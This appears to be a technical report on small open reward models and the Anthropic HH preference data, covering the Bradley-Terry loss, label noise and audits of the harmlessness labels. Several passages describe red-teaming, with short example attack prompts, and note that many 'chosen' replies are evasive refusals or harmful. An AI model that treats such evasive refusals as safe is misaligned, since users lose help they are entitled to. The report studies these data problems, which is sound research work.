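# Small Open Reward Models for Helpfulness and Harmlessness Training

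## What a reward model is and what it learns from a comparison

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to return a number instead of text. It takes a prompt and a response, and the number is meant to reflect how much people would like that response. Its main use is in training chat assistants. The assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the assistant being trained the policy, and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its early work, the AI company Anthropic called reward models "preference models".

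### Why comparisons

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward, so somebody has to supply the reward. A video game has a built-in score, but most tasks people want done do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. An engineer can write a rule in terms of the robot's sensors, but the rule will only approximate what the engineer wants, and the robot may satisfy it while spoiling the egg. Demonstrations help only where a person can perform the task. Asking a person to grade every attempt is impractical because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

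To get round this, they had people watch two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. A second network learned to predict the picks, and its predictions served as the reward. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. About an hour of such feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. They asked for comparisons instead of grades because they found comparisons easier for people to give "in some domains", and equally useful for learning.

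Written answers pose the same difficulty. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write down a clearly defined loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) for what people want from a model's output, so training uses preference data instead. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

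A simpler alternative is to show the model good answers and train it to imitate them. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. Learning from comparisons did much better than imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarizing an article. The two did about equally well on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests. This makes sense because a model that learns by imitation must either train on only the few best examples or copy many mediocre ones, while a comparison between two mediocre answers still provides information.

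### Helpful, honest, harmless

Annotators need some idea of what makes one answer better than another. The usual criteria come from the same paper by Askell and colleagues, who defined an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these three words partly because people would remember them.

Askell and colleagues describe a helpful assistant as one that clearly attempts the task, as concisely as it can, asks for details it lacks, and points out when a request rests on a bad idea, such as building a website in assembly language. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory content, politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences, though what counts as harmful varies between people, cultures and situations. An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses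 its uncertainty fairly. They thought honesty was the most objective of the three and so might need the least human input. Bai and colleagues did not focus on it explicitly because they expected other techniques to suit it better. Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 human comparisons is therefore called the HH data, for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The two remaining qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness, overlap more than their names suggest. If being harmed is never in a person's interest, and withholding a benefit always counts as a harm, then helpful and harmless mean the same thing. Askell and colleagues acknowledged this but kept the words separate because people find it easier to tell active harm from a withheld benefit. The drawback is that an assistant that refuses an innocent request has failed at helpfulness but can still look harmless. Some conflicts would also remain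 under any definition because they set one person against another, as when helping a would-be bomber would harm the neighbours.

How annotators apply the definitions of "helpful" and "harmless" affects a reward model more than the written definitions do. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers interpret the two words as they saw fit, so a model trained on those workers' choices learns their working sense of the words.

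### From a choice to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair contains one prompt and two responses, and an annotator has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The label includes no reason or grade. To derive a numerical score from these labels, nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

Lambert derives it in a few lines. Suppose every item has a hidden strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). An item twice as strong as its rival then wins two times in three. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a network's output, so write each one as the exponential of an unrestricted score r. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

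P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, applied to the score gap r(A) − r(B). Training looks for parameters that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making this loss small, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If a reward model scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.4, the gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%. If the annotator chose the first answer, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator chose the second, which the model gave a 31% chance, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17.

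These formulas depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would produce the same prediction and the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.4, so training does not fix the overall level. The level can also vary by prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The model could add ten points to every score for a cooking prompt and none to scores for tax law prompts without changing the loss. A raw score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and a higher score for a recipe than for a tax answer does not show that the recipe is better. Christiano and colleagues set the overall level by normalizing rewards to an average of zero before using them.

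The size of the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring response. Doubling every score would widen the gap from 0.8 to 1.6 and raise that probability from 69% to 83%. Chess ratings work the same way, and Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward score with about 174 Elo points, which makes the gap in the example about 139. Each label records only which response was preferred, so the model can learn the size of a gap only from many similar pairs. If annotators prefer the same kind of response in 69% of such pairs, a gap of 0.8 minimises the average loss.

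Bai and colleagues checked whether the sizes of the score gaps were accurate by sorting held-out pairs by gap and measuring how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the formula very closely, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident. They claim these results only for data resembling the training data.

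### Why a wrong label pulls hard

Training changes the parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss. The size of this slope with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the opposite of the recorded label. In the example, training widens the gap with a slope of size 0.31 if the label is correct, and narrows it with a slope of size 0.69 if the label is reversed.

| Score gap | Predicted preference | Loss, correct label | Loss, reversed label | Pull, correct label | Pull, reversed label |
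|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 | 1.17 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The imbalance grows quickly with the gap. At a gap of 4, one reversed label affects training about as much as 55 correct ones. Pairs the model already gets right barely change it, so a mislabelled easy pair has far more influence than its share of the data would suggest.

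The model also learns from its real mistakes this way, and the loss is computed the same way in both cases. Bai and colleagues describe a test question about American elections where their reward models strongly preferred a fluent, subtly false answer to one that admitted ignorance. If that pair had been in the training data, the large pull would have helped correct the error.

Christiano and colleagues limited the effect of wrong labels by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so the loss on any single label can't exceed about 3.0. At a score gap of 4, a reversed label produces a gradient of about 0.24 instead of 0.98. The standard loss for language reward models makes no such assumption, even though the labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only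 about 63% of the time. Much of that disagreement is probably honest difference of opinion, but the loss treats it the same way as an accidental click.

The Bradley-Terry model also makes a stronger assumption, that a single scale underlies all the choices. If A scores 0.8 above B and B scores 0.8 above C, then A must score 1.6 above C. People's preferences do not always fit such a scale. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* notes that preferences drift, depend on framing, can be circular when the choice is complex, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. If one annotator cares about warmth and another cares about brevity, a reward model trained on both can only average their preferences.

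Reward models are usually judged by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Guessing gets 50%. Some newer tests offer one good response among four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25% (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). Unlike the loss, accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores. A model that scored every chosen response 0.01 above the rejected one would have perfect accuracy but a loss of 0.69, almost the same as a model that gave both responses equal scores.

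### What counts as small and open

In this report, "small" means up to about 3 billion parameters, and most models of interest have more than 100 million. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) calls anything up to 8 billion small, while *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) goes down to 150 million. We use models of 8 billion or more as comparison points.

A reward model is open if anyone can download its weights (its trained parameters), whether or not its training data are public. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, four of which are small by this report's definition. They write that they collected and curated the 40 million preference pairs behind the series, but this does not commit them to publishing the pairs. Reward models trained on the HH data are easier to trace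 back to their source. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, counted more than 501 public ones as of October 2026.

The plainest reason to use a small model is memory. At the common two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model take up 6 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary graphics card. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes and several expensive cards. (Training takes a few times more memory than scoring in either case.)

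The cost of running a reward model matters more as the number of scores grows. In one training run by Wang and colleagues, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 12,000 prompts, so a single pass required 96,000 scores. Pan argues that this kind of expense at least ends when training does, whereas filtering data, or picking the best of several responses to each user request, keeps costing money. The volumes can be very large, as when Liu and colleagues used a reward model to help decide which of tens of millions of preference pairs needed relabelling.

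Asking a small chat model which response is better works badly without special training. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, on four of the six parts of RewardBench 2. It found the best of four responses 14% to 16% of the time, depending on how they put the question, which is worse than guessing. The reward model that Liu and colleagues trained from the Qwen3 model of that size averages 61% across all six parts. Even if it scored 100% on the two parts that Wang and colleagues left out, it would average 42% on the other four. At this size, nearly all of the ability to judge seems to come from the training on comparisons.

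Small models are also easier to study internally. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both, then switched off chosen neurons and measured the change in accuracy. They trained every parameter to keep the internals interpretable, although this limited how large their models could be. It is unclear how far such findings apply to large models. Bai and colleagues found that after RLHF, small policies got worse at general language tasks, while their 13- and 52-billion-parameter policies improved on tasks given without examples. They warned against naively extrapolating from work on small models alone.

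## How the Anthropic HH data were collected and what they contain

Bai and colleagues collected the HH data in two sets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, using nearly the same chat software but opposite instructions. Developers had trained more than 200 public models on the data by 2024, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024).

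### From a conversation to preference pairs

A crowdworker wrote a message to a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and saw two possible replies. The worker marked which one they preferred and how strongly. The chat continued from the preferred reply, and the worker wrote the next message. Bai and colleagues say a typical conversation contained about four comparisons, so the roughly 160,000 pairs come from around 40,000 conversations.

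In the helpfulness chats, workers asked for advice, information or help with writing, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness chats, they did what researchers call red-teaming. They tried to get the model to help with something bad, such as planning a bank robbery, or to produce toxic language, and at each turn they picked the more harmful reply.

In the helpfulness data, the reply labelled "chosen" is the one the worker picked, but in the harmlessness data it must be the one the worker did not pick. Workers there picked the more harmful reply, and a reward model trained on these pairs is supposed to give the less harmful reply the higher score.

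The rule for choosing replies also affects the conversation that precedes each pair. Helpfulness chats continue from the better reply at each turn, so they tend to improve. Because red-teaming chats continue from the worse reply, by the third or fourth turn the conversation already contains several bad ones. Bai and colleagues chose this red-teaming design because it let workers fully trick the model, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour. They came to think it made it harder to train a model that is both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to continue from the better reply.

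Anthropic also discarded every comparison where the worker had expressed the weakest available preference, and treated the rest equally, regardless of how strong the preference was.

### Whose idea of helpful and harmful

Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with heavier checking. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), who describe the red-teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, also left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective.

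The workers did get some guidance, including worked examples in the longer instructions for helpfulness chats. If a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs, an exact price is a terrible answer, because the model has no access to fares. A good answer acknowledges this limit and offers a rough figure. The instructions warn repeatedly about invented facts, statistics and websites. The warnings seem to have been only partly effective, since Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred replies with broken links.

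Some of this guidance mixes the criteria for the two datasets. Under the helpfulness instructions, the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, which is a rule about harmlessness. A message sent to the regular workers partway through the project suggested that they could treat confident inaccuracy as harmful, so a harmlessness label may reflect a factual mistake.

Anthropic recruited a fairly small group of Americans through two online job platforms, Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues assessed prolific workers on the quality and variety of their writing, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, and kept around 30 for regular work. A larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers did mostly red-teaming, on a less regular schedule. Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 of some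 300 workers produced 80% of the attacks. Two thirds of the red-team members who answered a survey had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population.

The scores of a reward model trained on the HH data therefore predict the preferences of perhaps a few dozen heavy contributors. Those preferences may be sound, but they come from fewer people than 160,000 labels might suggest.

### How much people agree with the labels

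The usual way to check labels is to have experts label a small sample and measure how often each worker matches them. Bai and colleagues found this hard to apply to open-ended chats. Workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the replies to difficult questions are harder to choose between. Another difficulty was that the models kept changing. The researchers also tried having workers review each other's conversations, but the resulting scores did not match their own impressions of who was doing good work. In the end, they did not filter workers by label quality.

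They measured agreement only afterwards. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers comes from about 320 pairs of test data, and Bai and colleagues call it poor compared with similar projects. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. A simple calculation gives a feel for the number. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, and that researcher and worker each find it with probability p, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

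p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63,

which gives p of about 0.75. On those assumptions, one label in four is wrong. The assumptions are generous to the idea of a right answer, since many of these pairs probably don't have one. The sample may also have been unusually hard: reward models scored several percentage points lower on it than on the full test set.

Later researchers have checked the labels with language models, and their results vary widely. At one extreme, *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo rejected the human ranking in only 18 of 2,000 randomly drawn pairs (0.9%). But the prompt told the model which reply people had preferred and asked whether that preference was reasonable. Labels pass this test much more easily than one in which the model picks a reply without knowing the human choice.

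*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searches the training data for pairs that contradict similar pairs, then uses a language model to judge whether each contradiction is real and which record is at fault. The model found fault with 32.4% of the roughly 8,500 most suspicious records, compared with 14.9% of 1,490 records drawn at random. Some of the flawed records rank a harmful set of instructions above a safe refusal.

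In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) studied an open reward model with 435 million parameters, trained on the HH data and some other datasets. It scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of the HH pairs it had been trained on. They also had GPT-4 Turbo judge how helpful and harmless each reply was. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after its HH training, compared with 86% of the pairs it got right both times. At least some of the reward model's apparent mistakes are therefore probably due to bad labels, unless the two models share a bias that people lack.

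None of these figures is a true error rate, because nobody has a set of correct answers to compare with. The 0.9% is a poor measure of label quality, given how the question was put to the judge. The 14.9% is more informative, since it comes from random records and a judge shown a conflicting example. Only the 63% compares human judgements with other human judgements.

### Three tranches, and what Anthropic released

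The data came in three tranches, depending on which model was writing the replies.

The base tranche used a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if every chat began with example conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Bai and colleagues call this a context-distilled model, and it had no training on human preferences. The second tranche used rejection sampling: the same kind of model wrote a batch of replies to each message, most often 16, and a reward model trained on the base tranche selected the best ones for the worker to compare. The online tranche came from assistants trained with RLHF, which Anthropic retrained roughly every week for about five weeks. During this last phase, some workers could also rewrite a reply, and their version was recorded as the preferred reply in a pair. This affected less than 10% of the tranche.

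The first four rows below come from Bai and colleagues. The last two use the sizes Chehbouni and colleagues give for the released files. The harmlessness figures are the total minus the helpfulness pairs.

| | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection-sampled | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | 22,000 | none |
| Total in the paper | 118,000 | 44,000 |
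| Released for training | 118,263 | 42,537 |
| Released for testing | 6,240 | 2,312 |

The helpfulness numbers match well. The harmlessness numbers leave a small puzzle, because Anthropic's description of the files states that the harmlessness data come from the base models only, while the paper lists 2,000 rejection-sampled pairs as well. The 42,537 training pairs fit the 42,000 from the base tranche, so Anthropic probably left the other 2,000 out. (Adding the test pairs gives 44,849, which looks like the paper's total of 44,000. But the same addition would put helpfulness more than 6,000 over.)

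The imbalance between the helpfulness and harmlessness data matters far more than the missing 2,000 pairs. Helpfulness pairs make up 73.5% of the training data and cover three generations of assistant, from a fairly crude one to one trained on human preferences. The harmlessness pairs all come from the crude one. They therefore contain no comparisons between two replies from a well-trained assistant to a dangerous request, although developers will want a reward model to score such replies.

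### What a pair looks like

Each line of a released file holds two whole conversations, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The two are identical up to the assistant's last reply, so users of the data have to split off the shared part to recover the prompt. The file does not record what kind of harm was at stake.

*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (2024) reproduces a typical helpfulness pair. A user wants to learn to play horseshoes, is told that the game takes two players and six or eight horseshoes, and asks what else is needed and what the rules are. The chosen reply gives the specifications of a horseshoe and adds that the game needs two stakes. The rejected reply explains that horseshoes come in different weights and that beginners usually throw the lighter ones. The paper uses the pair to show how readers can differ, since a strict scientist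 might like the precise specifications while a beginner might get more out of the tip about weights.

Harmlessness pairs can be just as close. In one example from Revel and colleagues, a user asks whether he can put bullet holes in a Chinese flag or would go to jail for it. One reply begins with "Sure" and then tells him to find another way to express himself. The other apologises and tells him to stop asking questions about the United States government. Neither reply answers the question, and neither seems very harmful. Whichever one the worker marked as more harmful, the label has the same weight in training as one that separates bomb-making instructions from a refusal.

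### The red-team transcripts are a separate dataset

Anthropic published another set of conversations in the same place, and the two are easy to confuse. The second set contains 38,961 transcripts of attempts to make an assistant misbehave. Ganguli and colleagues collected them between November 2021 and June 2022 from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Some of the models had no safety training, while others had been through RLHF or used a reward model to screen their replies.

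Each red-team record holds a single conversation and the attacker's rating, from 0 to 4, of how successful the attack was. It also includes the attacker's short description of the plan, the size and type of the model, and an anonymous worker number. A random 1,000 transcripts have topic tags as well. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot use these records because they contain no alternative reply to form a preference pair.

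The two datasets share an origin. Workers compared two replies at every turn of an attack, and Anthropic trained its harmlessness reward models on the comparisons from attacks on its 52-billion-parameter prompted model. This model therefore received 17,739 attacks, far more than any other.

Every record in the transcripts includes a harmlessness score for the assistant's worst reply. Anthropic's own reward model produced these scores, so a new model trained to predict them would also learn the old model's errors.

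To test how well people agree about harm, Ganguli and colleagues also had three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rate the attack's success on the same scale the attacker had used. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. People thus disagree about harm when they judge a whole conversation, as well as when they choose between two similar replies.

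### What the conversations are about

The two halves of the HH data barely overlap in subject. When Chehbouni and colleagues ran a topic model on each half, the only topic they shared was made up of generic words about the task, like "human", "assistant", "want" and "help". The helpfulness conversations are about cooking, history and holidays, and their characteristic words include "oregano" and "squash". The harmlessness conversations cover subjects such as digital piracy, relationships and alcohol, and their characteristic words are slurs and crime-related words.

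*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) filtered the HH data for examples that contain a claim and kept 18,064, most of them about matters of fact. A newer preference dataset put through the same filter had more examples about morals, relationships and how users see themselves.

To see what workers took "harmful" to mean, Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten clusters by similarity. Eight cover racist language, offensive language, theft, other illegal activities, sexual content, privacy, violence and drugs, and a ninth contains harmful pranks. They labelled the last one irrelevant because its prompts would not lead a model to say anything harmful. For example, one worker asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked what the assistant would spell in a bowl of alphabet soup. Other workers asked about violent crimes in earnest, and nothing in the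 files distinguishes their prompts from the irrelevant ones.

The spread of topics creates a risk of false associations. If a word appears mostly in conversations where someone is trying to cause harm, a model may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of harm. Chehbouni and colleagues looked for 50 identity terms, words that describe groups of people, and found that "old", "young" and "American" are more common in the helpfulness prompts, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness prompts.

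Pairs with one of the 50 terms in the prompt make up about 4% of the training set. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed them, the set shrank from 160,800 pairs to 154,076. The imbalance still matters, because a term that is rare overall and appears mainly next to abuse gives a model few chances to learn that it can also appear in an ordinary question. They also trained assistants with and without these pairs. A later section covers the results, which are relevant to why models refuse safe requests.

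### How harmless the "chosen" replies are

Their most striking finding concerns the chosen replies in the harmlessness data. They read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then labelled by hand a random sample of about 4,200 of the 42,000 training conversations. They did not question the workers' idea of harm and looked only at how the supposedly harmless reply handled the attacker's request.

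| Category | What the chosen reply does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to answer: nonsense, repetition, confusion or a request for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Complies with the request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

In one acceptable reply, the assistant tells a user who has called old people dirty and a burden that this sounds unfair, and offers to talk about it. In an unhelpful one, the assistant answers a request for perverse words with a placeholder in place of a word. In a harmful example, a detective with no leads asks whom he could frame for murder and says he is considering a homeless man already in jail. The chosen reply asks whether the detective has any homeless friends he could pick instead, while the rejected reply suggests accusing the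 man of a second killing.

Reply lengths are consistent with this. In helpfulness pairs, the chosen reply averages about 85 tokens (word fragments) and the rejected one about 77. In harmlessness pairs, the chosen reply tends to be shorter, averaging about 39 tokens against 50. Chehbouni and colleagues report the helpfulness averages, and the harmlessness averages are calculated from those and their averages for the full set.

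With 4,200 conversations, the sampling error in the percentages is only about one and a half percentage points either way. The labels are less reliable. The annotators also wrote the audit, and each conversation got only one label. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, the overall shares stayed close, but agreement on individual conversations was moderate, at 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Given the sizes of the three categories, that means the two labels matched about 70% of the time. For example, when the assistant said it would rather the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational, one annotator called the reply harmful and another called it acceptable.

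The categories also exclude some good replies. A request for more information counts as a failure, though it can be a sensible response to an ambiguous message. Some of the red-teaming prompts were innocent, and the right reply to those was an ordinary answer, which fits none of the three categories. The 11.8% might therefore be a little low, though only a very different reading of the conversations would make it high.

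Bai and colleagues asked workers which of two replies was more harmful, not whether the other was good, so these findings don't mean that 88% of the labels are wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues accept this, and call the result an "illusion of choice" because a worker who sees two bad replies can only point to the worse one. The reply about homeless friends may well be less harmful than the reply about a second killing. If so, the label is correct and a reward model can learn from it.

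Treating the chosen replies as good in themselves causes problems. Many training recipes, including the one Chehbouni and colleagues used in their experiments, begin by having the assistant imitate these replies, and an assistant trained this way will copy evasions and outright harmful answers in nearly equal measure. For a reward model, the problem is less obvious. If the audit's proportions hold across the whole training set, the chosen reply is a proper refusal or a thoughtful objection in only about 5,000 of the 160,800 pairs. In nearly four times as many, the chosen reply fails to answer.

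## Other open preference data and the effect of cleaning the labels

Each pair in the HH data has a label for helpfulness or for harmlessness, never both, so the data cannot show that one reply is more helpful than another but also more harmful. Later datasets label both qualities, or change who supplies the label and what form it takes. Other researchers have kept the existing pairs and tried to correct the labels.

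### Two labels on the same pair

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took most of its questions from the opening messages of Anthropic's red-team transcripts and used Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, to write several answers to each. About 70 full-time crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it fell into none of them. They then ranked the answers to each question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness, which produced 361,903 comparisons for each quality.

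Under the helpfulness instructions, workers had to ignore law and morality because "what is important is to get the job done", so a detailed, workable plan for a crime counted as more helpful than a vague one. Under the harmlessness instructions, a bare refusal was safe, but a refusal that added advice or legal facts was safer. Any safe answer had to rank above any unsafe one.

Even with these rules, workers often disagreed about the rankings. They agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful and 61% on which was less harmful. Both ranking figures are close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. Asking about helpfulness and harm separately makes it clearer what a label means, but it doesn't seem to make the comparisons much less noisy.

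The same research group tried to reduce the disagreement in its next dataset. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave 28 annotators GPT-4's suggested labels and reasoning to consult. The dataset has 166,800 preference pairs, with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and a single overall label, and it grades unsafe answers by severity. Crowdworkers agreed with researchers about 84% of the time and with GPT-4 about 82% of the time, though some of the agreement with GPT-4 is probably because they had read its suggestions first. Both datasets are licensed under CC BY-NC 4.0, which prohibits commercial use.

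One pair from PKU-SafeRLHF shows why the second label matters. A user asks for the most effective way to hack into a government database and steal classified information. Both replies recommend deceptive emails, but reply A says more about what the intruder could do once inside. The annotators marked A as more helpful and B as less harmful. They also marked both replies unsafe, at the highest severity level.

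Suppose ten people had instead given this pair one overall label each, six judging by safety and four by usefulness. A reward model minimises its average loss on those labels with a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of B. It would learn the same gap from ten people who split six to four over two nearly identical recipes, so the single label makes a sharp conflict between two qualities look like a near-tie. With separate labels, one reward model can learn that A is clearly more helpful and another that B is clearly less harmful, and the developer can decide how much weight to give each.

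The overall label also doesn't show that both replies are unsafe. The Bradley-Terry loss can't recover this because it depends only on the difference between two scores. Ji and colleagues therefore used the safe and unsafe marks in BeaverTails to add a second term to the loss of their harmlessness model, which they call a cost model because a higher score means more harm. The term pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so both replies in the hacking example should score above zero, with B closer to it. On held-out data, a 7-billion-parameter cost model put 95.6% of answers on the correct side of zero but ordered only 74.4% of pairs correctly.

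The effect of separate labels on the final assistant is harder to estimate. In the BeaverTails experiments, GPT-4 compared trained assistants with the original Alpaca-7B. An assistant trained with separate helpfulness and cost models won 86% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness. One trained on a single combined ranking won 65% and 69%. However, the two assistants were also trained with different algorithms. So were those in the PKU-SafeRLHF experiments, where separate labels gained only 3 to 6 points on helpfulness and 0.4 to 6 points on harmlessness. The benefit is probably real but smaller than in the BeaverTails results.

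Annotators may also fail to judge helpfulness separately from harmlessness. In another PKU-SafeRLHF pair, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One reply explains how, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The annotators judged the second reply both less harmful and more helpful, although the first should have been rated more helpful by the BeaverTails standard of completing the task.

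### Grades instead of choices

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, human annotators graded each response separately. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reports 10,679 prompts with two responses each, and lists the five graded attributes as helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Harmlessness is not graded. The grades run from 0 to 4. On the scale in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a helpfulness grade of 4 means the response fully matches the spirit of the request, while a 2 means it helps in part but misses the overall goal.

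Developers can turn the grades into preference pairs or train a model to predict them directly. Grades hold more information than chosen-or-rejected labels, which treat a 4 beating a 3 the same as a 4 beating a 0. Grading attributes separately also helps explain a preference, because developers can see whether annotators found the better response more accurate or merely longer.

Annotators can give high grades to well-written responses that contain mistakes. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* examined the 8,433 HelpSteer2 responses with the top grade and flagged those that made a language model worse at predicting other top-graded responses when shown to it as an example. It then matched the flagged responses with similar ones that had received low grades. A second language model confirmed that the grades contradicted each other in 18 of 70 matches, compared with 4 of 70 for unflagged responses.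 The mistakes included invented citations and wrong dates.

NVIDIA released the successor, HelpSteer3, in 2025 with more than 40,000 human comparisons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the labels as majority votes and the comparisons as covering general chat, science and engineering, code, and several languages. A majority vote reduces the effect of one careless annotator, but it also hides how much the annotators disagreed.

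### Labels from a language model

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to label harmlessness. The model read a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful reply, and had to answer A or B. Anthropic used the probabilities the model gave to the two answers as the label, so a label could be 70% to 30%, whereas a crowdworker's choice counts as 100% to 0%. Widening the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred reply and the other reply always lowers the loss with a crowdworker's label, but with a 70% label it does so only until the gap reaches log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

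A developer can also change the principle and relabel every pair without hiring anyone. But the labeling model's mistakes tend to be systematic. If it treats a polite tone as a sign of safety, it will do so across thousands of pairs, and a reward model trained on them will learn the pattern.

UltraFeedback uses model labels for helpfulness. GPT-4 graded four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts for qualities such as instruction-following and truthfulness. Many developers use a version that converts these grades into preference pairs, as *PLC-DPO* (2026) did for its main experiments. Open models can now do this kind of labelling too. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) built a synthetic helpfulness dataset patterned on the HH data, using an open 8-billion-parameter model to write the replies and an open 32-billion-parameter model to choose between them.

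### Votes from a forum

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) needed no annotators. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes each example as a Reddit post with two replies written by people, labeled by the community's votes. Ji and colleagues report 385,000 preferences across 18 subject areas, including cooking and legal advice. Early replies have longer to collect votes, so a reply counts as preferred only if it scored higher despite being posted later.

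These labels are cheap and come from people who cared enough about the subject to read the thread. But nobody asked the voters which reply was more helpful, and they may have voted for a joke or an opinion they shared. The votes also don't directly measure harmlessness.

Researchers were still using these collections in 2026. *Human or Synthetic?*, published in November, takes its human helpfulness data from HH, SHP and HelpSteer3. *PLC-DPO* uses the original HH data and also HH-Golden, which replaces the chosen replies with better ones from a newer model. This addresses Chehbouni and colleagues' finding that many chosen replies in the harmlessness data are evasive or harmful. But it may create another problem, because a reward model could then do well just by recognising the newer model's writing style.

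### Finding the wrong labels in the HH data

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used reward models to look for wrong HH labels. They trained ten models on the same pairs in different random orders, then averaged the ten score gaps between the chosen and rejected replies for each pair. For about 25% of the training pairs, the models on average scored the rejected reply higher, even after training on a label that favoured the other one.

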